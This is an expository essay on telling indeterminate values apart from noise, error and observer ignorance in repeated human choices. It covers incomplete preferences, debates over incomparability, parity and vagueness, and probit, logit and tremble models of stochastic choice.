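# Telling value indeterminacy apart from noise in observed human choices

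## Why might a person answer the same question differently?

People who face the same choice several times often choose differently, which economists and psychologists call stochastic choice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, trace the first report of it to 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and found that many of them gave different answers to the same question. In Agranov and Ortoleva's own experiment, 90% of subjects switched between gambles when the same question came up three times at long intervals. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why, and about what an observer may infer about a person's values from answers that vary.

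Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her family and one abroad that pays better. On ten different days, an interviewer asks her which she would take and requires her to pick one, a format known as a forced choice. She picks each job five times. As far as the interviewer knows, neither offer has changed.

The closest real counterpart comes from medical ethics. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analyzed 52 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any repeated pair.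 On the controversial pairs, some individuals always gave the same answer and others split evenly between the two, so the woman's record is possible but extreme. In a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 participants over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

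### Preference, indifference and incomplete preference

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, a preference is a person's own evaluation of one thing compared with another. The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. Let H be the job near home and A the job abroad. If H ≽ A holds for her and A ≽ H does not, she strictly prefers H, written H ≻ A. If both hold, she is indifferent, meaning the two jobs are exactly equal in value to her. If neither holds, she has an incomplete preference and does not rank the two jobs.

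A preference relation is complete if it ranks every pair of options. Transitivity links the rankings of different pairs. Suppose a third job, C, is in a city two hours from her family. If H is at least as good as C for her, and C is at least as good as A, transitivity requires that H be at least as good as A.

"I'm indifferent" and "I can't decide" are easy to confuse in everyday speech, but transitivity shows how they differ. Suppose someone is indifferent between staying near her family and taking a job abroad, and the employer abroad then adds a small bonus. She prefers the job with the bonus to the job without it, so by transitivity she must now prefer it to staying, however small the bonus is. If her preference is instead incomplete, she may find the improved offer just as hard to compare with staying as the original one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan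 and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no meaningful reason either way, while someone deciding between her mother and a thousand strangers has powerful reasons on both sides.

Indifference and incomplete preferences can each lead a person who makes no mistakes to choose differently on different occasions. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) distinguishes a maximum, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal option, which no other available option beats. If a woman is indifferent between jobs H and A, both are maxima. If her preferences are incomplete and don't rank the two jobs, neither is a maximum, but both are maximal. In either case, she can pick H on Monday and A on Thursday without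 acting against her preferences.

Economists describe her record with a stochastic choice function, P(x, S), the probability that she picks option x from the menu S. Here the observed share is P(H, {H, A}) = 0.5, which can be read as a frequency or as a probability. As a frequency, it rests on only ten answers, and someone whose chance of picking H was 0.7 on every occasion, independently of the others, would still produce a five-five split about one time in ten. Ok and Tserenjigmid separate two views of P as a probability. Psychologists tend to think of the choosing itself as probabilistic. Many economists follow Charles Manski, who proposed in 1977 that the person may choose in a determinate way while the modeller has only part of the information needed to predict her. On this second view, the randomness is in the modeller's description, and there may be none in the person.

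### Three explanations of the record

The first explanation is value indeterminacy, which means that the woman's own values, taken together, neither make one job better nor make the two exactly equal. The formal counterpart is an incomplete preference. Value indeterminacy explains why her values do not commit her to one answer, but it does not predict a five-five split. Something else has to determine her answer each day, such as her mood or the order in which the interviewer names the jobs. If that influence were the same every day, she would give the same answer all ten times.

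Choice error is also a claim about her, but here she does have a preference when she answers and chooses against it through inattention, miscalculation or a slip. Perhaps she always prefers the job near her family, but on some days converts the foreign salary at the wrong exchange rate. If her preference never changed, she must have chosen wrongly on exactly half the occasions, which is a lot to attribute to carelessness. In the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer 1% of the time or less on easy pairs, and 12 to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Slips should be about as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones, so they can hardly explain the higher rate. Miscalculation might, since it presumably becomes more common as the comparison gets harder.

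Learner's uncertainty is the observer's incomplete knowledge of the woman's preferences. Suppose she takes the job abroad whenever its salary, converted at that day's exchange rate, exceeds a figure she has in mind, and otherwise stays near home. Her ten answers then follow a strict rule, but they look random to the interviewer, who recorded only "home" or "abroad" and never checked the exchange rate.

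A gap in an observer's knowledge of a person's values can look much like a gap in the values themselves. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives two small examples with options scored on three criteria. In the first, one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless the other beats it by two or more points on any criterion. Under this rule, (0, 0, 2) is not at least as good as (1, 1, 0), because it does at least as well on only one criterion. Nor is (1, 1, 0) at least as good as (0, 0, 2), because it does better on two criteria but loses the third by two points, which acts as a veto. The rule is already fully specified, so asking more questions would not change this result.

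In the second case, the observer knows only that the person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a criterion on which two options tie makes no difference to how she compares them. The observer can then infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2). This last pair looks just as unranked to the observer as the one in the first case, but the person may have a clear preference about it, which the observer could learn by asking.

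More than one of the three explanations can be true at once. Learner's uncertainty is compatible with either of the others, since an observer can be ignorant of an indeterminacy as easily as of a preference. Value indeterminacy and choice error exclude each other for one pair of options at one moment, because an error goes against a preference, and she has no preference between the jobs if her values rank neither higher. If she means to say "home" when her values rank neither job higher, but says "abroad", she has misspoken but has not picked the worse job. Across ten days, however, both can occur. Her values might leave the matter open for most of the fortnight but clearly favour home in the week her father falls ill, and on one day of that week she might still tick the wrong box. The record would then contain answers of each kind but would not show which is which.

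### Other sources of varying answers

These ten answers could also result from changes in her tastes, in which case each answer was correct on the day she gave it. Random-utility models, the standard statistical treatment of varying choices, are usually interpreted in a similar way, with each choice maximising a utility that contains a random part. Her answers may also change as she thinks the question over. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews on kidney allocation in which four participants changed their view of whether some feature of a patient was relevant while they were reasoning about it, and four others wanted more information before making a firm judgment.

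Ok and Tserenjigmid add experimentation, where a person who knows what she likes best may still try something else now and then. This explanation fits choices between restaurants better than choices between hypothetical jobs, because answering "abroad" teaches her nothing about living there. They also mention varying attention, where she sometimes misses an option or part of it, and deliberate randomising, where she wants to give mixed answers. They call indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation "neither exclusive nor exhaustive" as motives, and the same is true of the longer list.

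The wording of the question can also matter. Cailloux and Destercke describe a 1988 study of two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When researchers asked people to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. When they asked a second group to name the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. The answers moved in a predictable direction with the method of asking, which random slips alone would not produce. Because the two groups were different people, though, the result does not show any one person changing her mind.

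### What her values settle, what she would report, what she does

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish three facts about the woman. The first is whether her values settle which job is better. The second is what she would say if she could answer freely, which might be that she prefers one job, that the jobs are equal, or that she cannot say. The third is which job she names in the interview.

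Some definitions of preference merge these levels. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists have not followed him. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as preferring one option only if her attraction to it remains stable over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes of context. By that standard the woman's preferences are incomplete as soon as her answers vary, even if every variation was an error. The definition works for someone who wants a testable condition, but it can't distinguish indeterminacy from error because it counts both as incompleteness.

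A person can be undecided, meaning unable to say which option she prefers, even though her values are determinate. She may just not have thought enough about the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an incomplete preference uniquely resolvable if there is only one way to complete it, typically because the person already had a complete ranking but had yet to work it out. In other cases there are several ways to complete the preference, or none, because she cannot put the advantages of the two options on a common scale. Value indeterminacy refers to these cases, and philosophers disagree about what would make a person's values indeterminate.

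She might also say "home" on all ten days because her parents expect it, even though her values favour neither job. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that her values favour one job over the other. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) describes the general difficulty using a single forced choice: an undecided person has to choose something, and a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

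### Why the explanation matters

Suppose the interviewer is building an adviser, human or automated, that will recommend a job to her. If her varying answers were errors, the adviser should infer the preference behind them and recommend that job, even against some of her own answers. If the interviewer has missed the exchange rate, the interviewer should ask more questions. If her values are indeterminate, repeating the same question won't help, because there is no hidden ranking to recover. An adviser that assumes there is one will probably score the two jobs as equal, since she picked each half the time. It will then treat her as indifferent, and a trivial pay rise abroad will be enough for it to recommend that she leave her family. Flanigan and Si see the same danger in systems that learn from forced comparisons, where at best the forced answer erases the conflict, and at worst the person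 answers arbitrarily and the learner draws the wrong conclusion.

It is hard to decide how to treat changes in a person's answers, because the same pattern can have causes that call for opposite responses. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. This may have been fatigue, in which case a system trained on their answers should arguably discount the later ones. Or the participants may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are the ones to trust. Even with several sessions of choices from each person, the researchers could not reliably tell which explanation applied to a given individual, because they had the choices but not the reasons for them.

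## What would make a person's values indeterminate?

Philosophers who hold that a person's values can leave a choice open need to explain what would settle it. One account comes from metaethical constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes as the view that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Sharon Street defends a Humean version, in which each person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her 2008 definition, which says that something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons. Passing that scrutiny makes it a reason, and no further fact determines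 whether the judgement is correct.

So if a woman judges that her parents' age is a reason to take the job near home (H), and she still holds that judgement after comparing it with everything else she takes to be a reason, it is a reason for her. The same goes for the salary of the job abroad (A).

### How one standpoint can support two answers

The judgements that count include some that a person has never made explicitly. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, adapts Street's example of someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only get there by plane. On Street's view, she has a reason to take the plane, because judging that she must reach an end commits her to the necessary means.

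Street also has a rule for conflicts between judgements. Suppose someone judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. The judgement about her health wins because she holds it more deeply, meaning that it supports, and is supported by, many of her other judgements about what she has reason to do.

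The two jobs may be harder to resolve. Suppose the woman thinks she should live near her parents as they grow old and also take the best opening her career offers. These principles didn't conflict until the offers arrived. Now she can restore coherence by deciding that careers come first only when family doesn't suffer, which favours H, or that parents come first only when they actually need help, which favours A. If she holds both principles about equally deeply, Street's rule doesn't determine which decision she should make. Her values would then be indeterminate, because the conflict would remain after she had learned all the facts and thought the matter through.

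How often values are indeterminate in this way depends on whether depth is an exact quantity. If it were, two commitments would rarely be equally deep, so one would prevail in nearly every conflict. Indeterminacy would be common only if depth is imprecise, so that in many pairs of commitments neither is deeper. The rule for the chili case is compatible with both possibilities.

### Levy's objection

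Levy argues that constructivism gives the wrong result for people whose judgements contradict each other. In Levy's example, a diner judges that she ought to have something for lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. She judges that she ought, all things considered, to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup, knowing that she can't have both. Levy stipulates that she holds both views at once and isn't just undecided. According to Street, someone who knowingly contradicts herself like this hasn't made a genuine judgement, and only genuine judgements create reasons. The diner would then have no reason to choose either dish, though both are nourishing and cheap. Levy finds this highly implausible. The natural thing to say is that she has some reason for each and has overstated both.

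Levy considers several replies and rejects them all. The rule about depth doesn't help, because the person choosing between the dishes holds both judgements weakly and about equally. Her verdict for each dish also can't imply the more modest judgement that she has some reason to choose it, because a failed judgement implies nothing.

A more promising reply starts from her judgement that she ought to have lunch, which is coherent. Soup is a sufficient means to lunch, though not a necessary one, so Street could add that anyone who ought to pursue an end has a reason to take any sufficient means to it. Levy answers with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Killing oneself is a sufficient means of ending hunger, yet a hungry person seems to have no reason to do it. Defenders of the principle say that she does have a reason, but one too weak to be worth mentioning. A constructivist can't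 easily accept this, because a very weak implied reason would then override the person's own deeply held judgement that she has no reason to kill herself.

Street could make an exception for means that the person judges she has no reason to take. Levy sees no principled ground for limiting this exception to sufficient means. If it also covered necessary means, a traveller who saw no reason to board a plane would lose her reason to get to Rome. Another option is a principle that anyone who ought to have soup or salad has some reason for each, but the suicide example is again a problem. Street could also accept the result, as she accepts that a perfectly coherent person with repugnant or self-destructive values may be making no mistake. But the diner is confused and needs guidance, and Levy thinks it is hardly reasonable to tell her to "go for it", meaning have no lunch.

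The objection has less force against the woman with two offers. She judges that her parents are a reason to stay and that the salary is a reason to leave, and these judgements are consistent. On Street's view, she has a reason to take each job, and the only open question is which she has more reason to take. Levy's diner makes no such judgements, because by stipulation she doesn't regard the merits of either dish as reasons. The woman would be in the diner's position only if she held both "I ought to stay" and "I ought to go" as final verdicts, with no underlying judgements about her parents or the salary.

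### Several utility functions for one person

Economists can represent the two repairs with two utility functions. Standard expected utility theory derives a single function from several axioms about preferences, including completeness. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann began work on what remains if one drops completeness and keeps the rest. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions, U, can then represent the person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities:

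p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

The set U contains a person's admissible utility functions. If all of them rank option p above option q, she prefers p. If some rank p higher and others rank q higher, her preference between the two is incomplete. A single utility function couldn't represent this, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are ordered or equal. Her preferences also determine U, apart from rescalings and mixtures that don't affect any ranking.

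Suppose each job has scores for closeness to family and pay, and the woman has two admissible functions, one that gives double weight to family and one that gives double weight to pay. C is the job two hours from her family, and A+ is the job abroad with a small raise.

| Job | Family | Pay | Family counted double | Pay counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| A | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
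| A+ | 3 | 10 | 16 | 23 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 17 | 13 |

She prefers H to C and A+ to A because both functions rank those pairs that way. The functions rank H and A differently, so she ranks neither above the other, even with the raise. Both functions would rank the job abroad above H only if its pay score were above 14. She doesn't rank A against C either, but she prefers a coin toss between H and A to C, because the toss has an expected utility of 17.5 on one function and 18.5 on the other, while C has 17 and 13.

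An observer who averaged the two columns would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent between H and A, which both average 18, while A+ averages 19.5. The average also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling every number in the column that favours family doesn't change that column's rankings, but the average then favours H by 28 to 25.5. The rule that every function must agree doesn't depend on the scale.

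An incomplete preference can come from imprecise beliefs as well as from imprecise tastes, but only imprecise tastes make a person's values indeterminate. In the economist Truman Bewley's 1986 model, a person has one utility function but several probability distributions, and she prefers an option only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose H is worth 10 to the woman, and the job abroad is worth 14 if the firm survives and 4 if it fails. The job abroad is better if the firm's chance of survival is above 60%, but her evidence only narrows the chance to between 40% and 80%. She can't rank the jobs, although she knows exactly what she wants. The firm's accounts might let her rank them, but they wouldn't help her decide how much her family matters compared with pay.

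### The small-improvement argument

Nothing so far shows that anyone's values really are indeterminate. The best-known argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal is the small-improvement argument. According to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, Ronald de Sousa first made it in 1974 as an objection to the completeness axiom, and Joseph Raz gave the most influential version, about value, in 1985. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, makes it part of a larger case about hard comparisons. An earlier example of hers, based on Raz's, compares a career as a clarinetist with one as a lawyer and adds ten dollars to the clarinetist's salary. For the two jobs, the argument has three premises:

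1. Neither H nor A is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than H.

H and A are therefore not equally good. If they were, premise 2 and transitivity would make A+ better than H, which contradicts premise 3.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 2. The usual argument for premise 1 is that each job is better in some respect and no way of weighing those respects is privileged. Derek Parfit similarly claimed that when two ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which pain is worse. Premise 1 in turn supports premise 3, since a small raise does little to make the jobs easier to compare.

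The argument's weak point is the word "not" in premises 1 and 3. A person who considers the two jobs will readily agree that neither is clearly better, but the argument needs the stronger claim that neither is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague words such as "better than". Chang concedes that the argument on its own is consistent with vagueness.

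### Incomparability and parity

Taken at face value, the premises show that none of the three standard relations holds between the jobs. Many philosophers call such options incomparable. Chang agrees that none of the three holds but thinks the options are still comparable through a fourth relation, parity. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's argument into three parts: the standard relations fail, the items are comparable, and vagueness doesn't explain the difficulty.

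Her chaining argument supports the claim that H and A are comparable. It begins with a miserable job abroad that is plainly worse than H, and therefore comparable with it. The job's pay then rises in tiny steps until the job becomes A. A tiny change in one respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so A is comparable with H too. If A is also neither better than H, worse than H nor equal to it, the two must be comparable in some fourth way.

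However, arguments of this form would also prove that a single grain is a heap, by starting with a real heap and removing one grain at a time. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the way "heap" is and that the chaining argument depends on that vagueness. Chang anticipated this objection and denied that the predicate is vague, but Elson argues that her defence fails. If he is right, the small steps don't show that A and H are comparable, and the case for parity needs other support.

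Some of that support may come from analysing value in terms of attitudes. On the account that Wlodek Rabinowicz favours, one option is better than another if preferring it is required, and two are equally good if indifference is required. If the woman may reasonably prefer either job, then neither is better and they aren't equally good. Each admissible utility function would then describe preferences she could reasonably have. Dorr and colleagues object that she might be required either to prefer H or to be indifferent, without being required to do one in particular. H would then be at least as good as A, and A would not be at least as good as H. That normally makes H better, but on this account it would not be, because she isn't required to prefer it.

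### Vagueness

Broome thinks apparent incomparability is really vagueness. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, and perhaps "better than" doesn't either, so it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that H is better than A. His argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle, which Gustafsson (2018) states for any comparative in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* Applied to "better than", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

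Suppose the employer abroad raises the salary a little at a time. H is better at low salaries, A is better at high ones, and in between there is a zone of doubt. Suppose also that the jobs in this zone are incomparable, meaning it is false that either is better. The top of the zone can hardly be sharp, because a single extra dollar would then make A better. So there must be salaries at which it is clearly false that H is better but unclear whether A is. The collapsing principle implies that A is better at those salaries, which contradicts its being unclear. If the edges are blurred, then, there can be no zone of incomparability between them, and Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

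The collapsing principle itself looks false. Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so it must already include some of the crown. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue can't include all of the crown. It follows that only part of the crown belongs to the statue, which is certainly false. Gustafsson also finds the principle implausible, though he argues that it doesn't rule out borderline cases.

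The vagueness reading can be defended without the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these comparisons, and he doesn't rely on Broome's argument. But without the principle, we lose the proof that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model that allows both.

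Chang replies that vagueness doesn't fit what happens when people try to resolve a hard case. If a man is borderline bald, we can arbitrarily decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to ask. If the woman arbitrarily decides to call the job abroad better, the question of how the jobs compare still seems open. Chang calls this the problem of "resolutional remainder". The argument is suggestive, but a defender of vagueness could say that the question feels open because so much depends on it, whereas very little usually depends on whether someone counts as bald.

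### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that no comparative expression in ordinary language allows for incomparability. They hold that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other, and they think the same applies to "healthy", "beautiful" and other adjectives we use to compare things.

One argument against incomparability starts with inferences that people accept without hesitation, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's. So Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. People don't make the same kind of inference with relations that do leave pairs unranked. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor. Defenders of incomparability therefore have to explain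 why speakers go wrong about comparatives in particular.

A further argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. If the small-improvement argument works, some law career is incomparable with both a clarinet career and the same clarinet career with ten dollars more. The same should hold for each further ten dollars, so a chain of incomparable pairs connects the worst clarinet career to the best. But by Strong Monotonicity, a good career is never incomparable with one that isn't good, so either every career in the chain is good or none is, which is absurd. Avoiding this conclusion would require incomparability to stop exactly where good careers begin. Since similar principles hold for "very good" and "extremely good", there would have to be many such breaks, and nothing about a ten-dollar difference suggests that any exist.

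Defenders of incomparability can use the admissible functions in the table to challenge Strong Monotonicity. Suppose a job counts as good if every function scores it above 14. Then A is good and C is not, but A isn't better than C, so Strong Monotonicity fails. Dorr and colleagues could reply that C is a borderline good job, since one function scores it 17, and that the principle applies only to jobs that aren't good. The dispute is then about whether scoring 14 or below on one admissible function is enough to make a job not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) defends incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity.

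If Dorr and colleagues are right, either one of the two jobs is better or they are exactly equal, but it is a borderline matter which of these is true. Economists' incomplete preferences can still be coherent, because Dorr and colleagues allow that people can stipulate technical uses that break the pattern, as logicians do when they use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". An economist can likewise define ≽ as agreement among all admissible functions and leave pairs unranked. On Dorr and colleagues' view, the functions would be different ways of making "better" precise, and it would be wrong to say outright that neither job is better, though the woman's values would still not settle which one is.

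### A ranking the person does not know

A skeptic can say that one job is better for the woman, or that the two are equal, and that she doesn't know which. The premises of the small-improvement argument would then describe her ignorance. This differs from learner's uncertainty because the woman herself is uncertain.

Constructivists have to take this possibility seriously. If her reasons can depend on commitments she hasn't noticed, as in the Rome example, one of those commitments may favour one of the jobs. Chang argues for parity by elimination, and *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes ignorance as one of the explanations already ruled out. Ignorance is hard to rule out in a particular person's life, though. The longer someone reflects with full information and still finds no answer, the less likely it seems that there is one to find, but she might always have missed something.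 Ignorance and vagueness may not even be distinct, since on Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, a borderline case has a definite answer that nobody can know.

### What each reading predicts about choice

None of these readings determines how often the woman will choose each job. If the jobs are incomparable, she may still take either after the small raise. She should avoid only an option that every admissible function ranks below another available option, such as A when A+ is available. Parity permits the same choices, but in Chang's view a person can rationally justify choosing between options on a par and can't do so between incomparable ones. Her answers would look the same in both cases. Bewley gets a firmer prediction only by also assuming inertia, which means that people keep what they have unless an alternative is definitely better. Under that assumption, she would stay in the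 job near home if she already had it.

When a word is vague, no rule settles how to act in borderline cases. If someone choosing between a job at home and one abroad treats "better" as people treat other vague words, her answers might shift gradually from "home" to "abroad" as the salary abroad rises. Someone with exact preferences who makes more mistakes when the options are close would show the same gradual shift.

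Ignorance of her own ranking gives more definite predictions, but only with an assumption about how she chooses when unsure. She should want information and advice, since there is an answer to find. If she also chooses by her best estimate, and thinks the two functions in the table are equally likely to be right and measured on the same scale, H and A tie at 18 and the small raise should lead her to take the job abroad. Under incomparability, the raise leaves both choices open. This difference may not show up in how often she picks each job, because a person who doesn't know her own ranking may also refuse to act on an estimate of it.

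## How do random-utility models explain varying choices?

None of these accounts of indeterminacy predicts how often the woman will pick each job. Random-utility models do, because they give each job a number and add a random amount to it. Each time the interviewer asks, she compares two sums,

U(H) = v(H) + ε(H) and U(A) = v(A) + ε(A),

and takes the job with the larger one. The fixed utility v stays the same from one occasion to the next, while the random term ε takes a new value each time. She therefore picks the job near home whenever ε(A) − ε(H) is smaller than v(H) − v(A). If F(x) is the probability that this difference between the random terms falls below x, then

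P(H, {H, A}) = F(v(H) − v(A)).

Modellers usually assume that the random terms favour neither job, so F(0) = ½. As v(H) rises above v(A), she picks H more often, but she still picks A whenever its random term exceeds H's by more than v(H) − v(A).

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, as a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale. Jacob Marschak brought it into economics in 1960 under the name random utility maximisation.

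### Probit and logit

Thurstone assumed that the random terms follow normal distributions, which gives the probit model:

P(H, {H, A}) = Φ((v(H) − v(A)) / σ), where σ² = σ(H)² + σ(A)² − 2rσ(H)σ(A).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, σ(H) and σ(A) are the standard deviations of the two random terms, and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone used the formula in reverse. He took the share of judgments favouring one item, found the number of standard deviations corresponding to it, and multiplied by σ to get the distance between the items. The distance is positive for shares above 50% and negative for shares below 50%.

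The logit model came from a different direction. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version for paired comparisons in 1952, which many developers now use to train AI systems on human judgments. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a general version from the assumption that each option has a strength w and that people pick options in proportion to their strengths, so that P(H, {H, A}) = w(H) / (w(H) + w(A)). Setting w = e^(μv) turns this into

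P(H, {H, A}) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(v(H) − v(A)))).

This is also a random-utility model, because independent random terms with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produce exactly this formula. The slope μ determines how sharply her choices respond to a difference in utility. According to the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit*, every option becomes equally likely as μ approaches zero, and she always takes the option with the highest fixed utility as μ grows without bound.

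Suppose the interviewer also asks the woman about pairs of jobs in one city that differ by $1,000 in pay and in minor ways that average out. She takes the better-paid job 73% of the time. If the interviewer measures utility in thousands of dollars, the difference in v is 1, and the logit formula gives μ = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 per $1,000. The formula then predicts that she will take the better-paid job 88% of the time when the difference is $2,000.

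If the same slope applies to H and A, we can use her choices between them to estimate how much living near her family is worth to her. Suppose A, the job abroad, pays $10,000 a year more than H, the job near home, and she still picks H 88% of the time. Under the model, H is worth $2,000 a year more to her than A, so being near her family is worth $12,000 a year. If she picks each job half the time, the model's estimate is exactly $10,000.

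The next table compares three models, each set to match the 73% figure at $1,000. The entries are the percentage of times she takes the better-paid job.

| Extra pay | Logit | Probit | Constant tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 73.1 |
| $1,000 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| $2,000 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| $5,000 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 73.1 |

Logit and probit are nearly the same except when one option is much better, so researchers often choose between them for convenience. In the tremble model, by contrast, the woman strictly prefers one job and picks the other by accident with a fixed probability, here 27%, however much is at stake. Her choices then show which job she prefers but not by how much.

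A constant tremble fits badly with the kidney studies, where people changed their answers far more often on controversial pairs than on easy ones. It would also mean that the woman's five-five split carries no information about which job she prefers. But trembles account for slips that the smooth curves miss. A person can tick the wrong box even when one job pays $5,000 more, and probit allows for this only once in a thousand answers. Modellers can combine the two by assuming that the woman answers at random on, say, 2% of occasions and follows the logit formula otherwise, so that her probability of choosing a given job never exceeds 99%.

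### Errors, changing tastes and unseen factors

The formulas don't specify what the random term stands for. Thurstone left this open deliberately because he knew he couldn't tell an inherently random process from one with many unmeasured causes.

One interpretation treats v as the woman's preference and ε as the error she makes when she overrates one of the jobs on a particular day. If v(H) is greater than v(A), every answer of "abroad" is a choice error. Unlike trembles, these errors are more common when the jobs are close in value and therefore harder to compare.

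The random term can also represent changing tastes. On this view U is what she really wants that day, so she never chooses wrongly, and v is only an average over days. If she wakes up each morning with one of the two admissible utility functions from the earlier table, each with probability ½, she will pick H over A half the time, and she will always prefer the job abroad with a small raise (A+) to the same job without it. She will still pick H over A+ half the time, because the raise is too small to change how the job abroad ranks against H under either function.

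This makes a random-utility model look much like an incomplete preference. But a person with an incomplete preference has all her admissible utility functions at once, with no probabilities attached, and none of them alone gives her ranking. In the changing-tastes model, she has a complete ranking every morning, though not always the same one.

Finally, ε can stand for what the observer doesn't know. The economist Daniel McFadden, who made logit a practical tool, describes his reasoning in ACCESS Magazine. He started with a population whose tastes vary. The costs and other attributes of the options determine a tipping point at which people switch from one to another. Suppose each of a thousand graduates has a minimum sum for which they would move away from their family. If a job abroad pays $10,000 more, the share who accept it is the share whose minimum is below $10,000. Each graduate follows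 a strict rule, and the observer needs probabilities only because they don't know each graduate's minimum.

Charles Manski's 1977 list of what the random term can contain is broader, and includes attributes of the options that the analyst didn't record, differences in taste between people, measurement errors, and the analyst's choice of the wrong form of equation. The exchange rate that the interviewer never checked would be an unrecorded attribute. A large random term may therefore reflect the quality of the data more than anything about the person.

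These interpretations can agree about one pair of options and disagree about others. Suppose the woman chooses between A and A+, which is the same job with $100 more. If independent errors affect her view of each, the logit slope of 1 implies that she turns down the free $100 on 47.5% of occasions. If her tastes change but she always wants more money, she never turns it down. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, count this kind of result against models that add independent errors to a fixed expected utility. Random expected utility, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2006, draws a new utility function for each choice and avoids the problem. Thurstone's formula can also avoid it if her errors about A and A+ are almost perfectly correlated and equally large, because the errors then cancel and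 she nearly always takes the extra money.

Risky options separate the interpretations more clearly. Suppose she picks H over A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 2. Both employers then announce a hiring freeze, so whichever offer she pursues has only a 25% chance of going through, with the same fallback if it fails. The difference in expected utility shrinks to 0.5. If errors of the same size as before affect her judgment, she will pursue H only 62% of the time. If her tastes change from day to day instead, she will pursue whichever job she favours that day, so she will still pursue H 88% of the time.

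Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider what this means for the Allais paradox, a well-known challenge to expected utility theory. In one form of it, the common ratio effect, people prefer a sure payment to a chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger one when the experimenter cuts both probabilities by the same factor. Expected utility theory rules out this switch. However, if independent errors affect choices, someone whose preferences fit the theory can still choose the smaller payment less often after the cut, just as the woman went from 88% to 62%. Simply comparing frequencies would then count noise as a violation of the theory.

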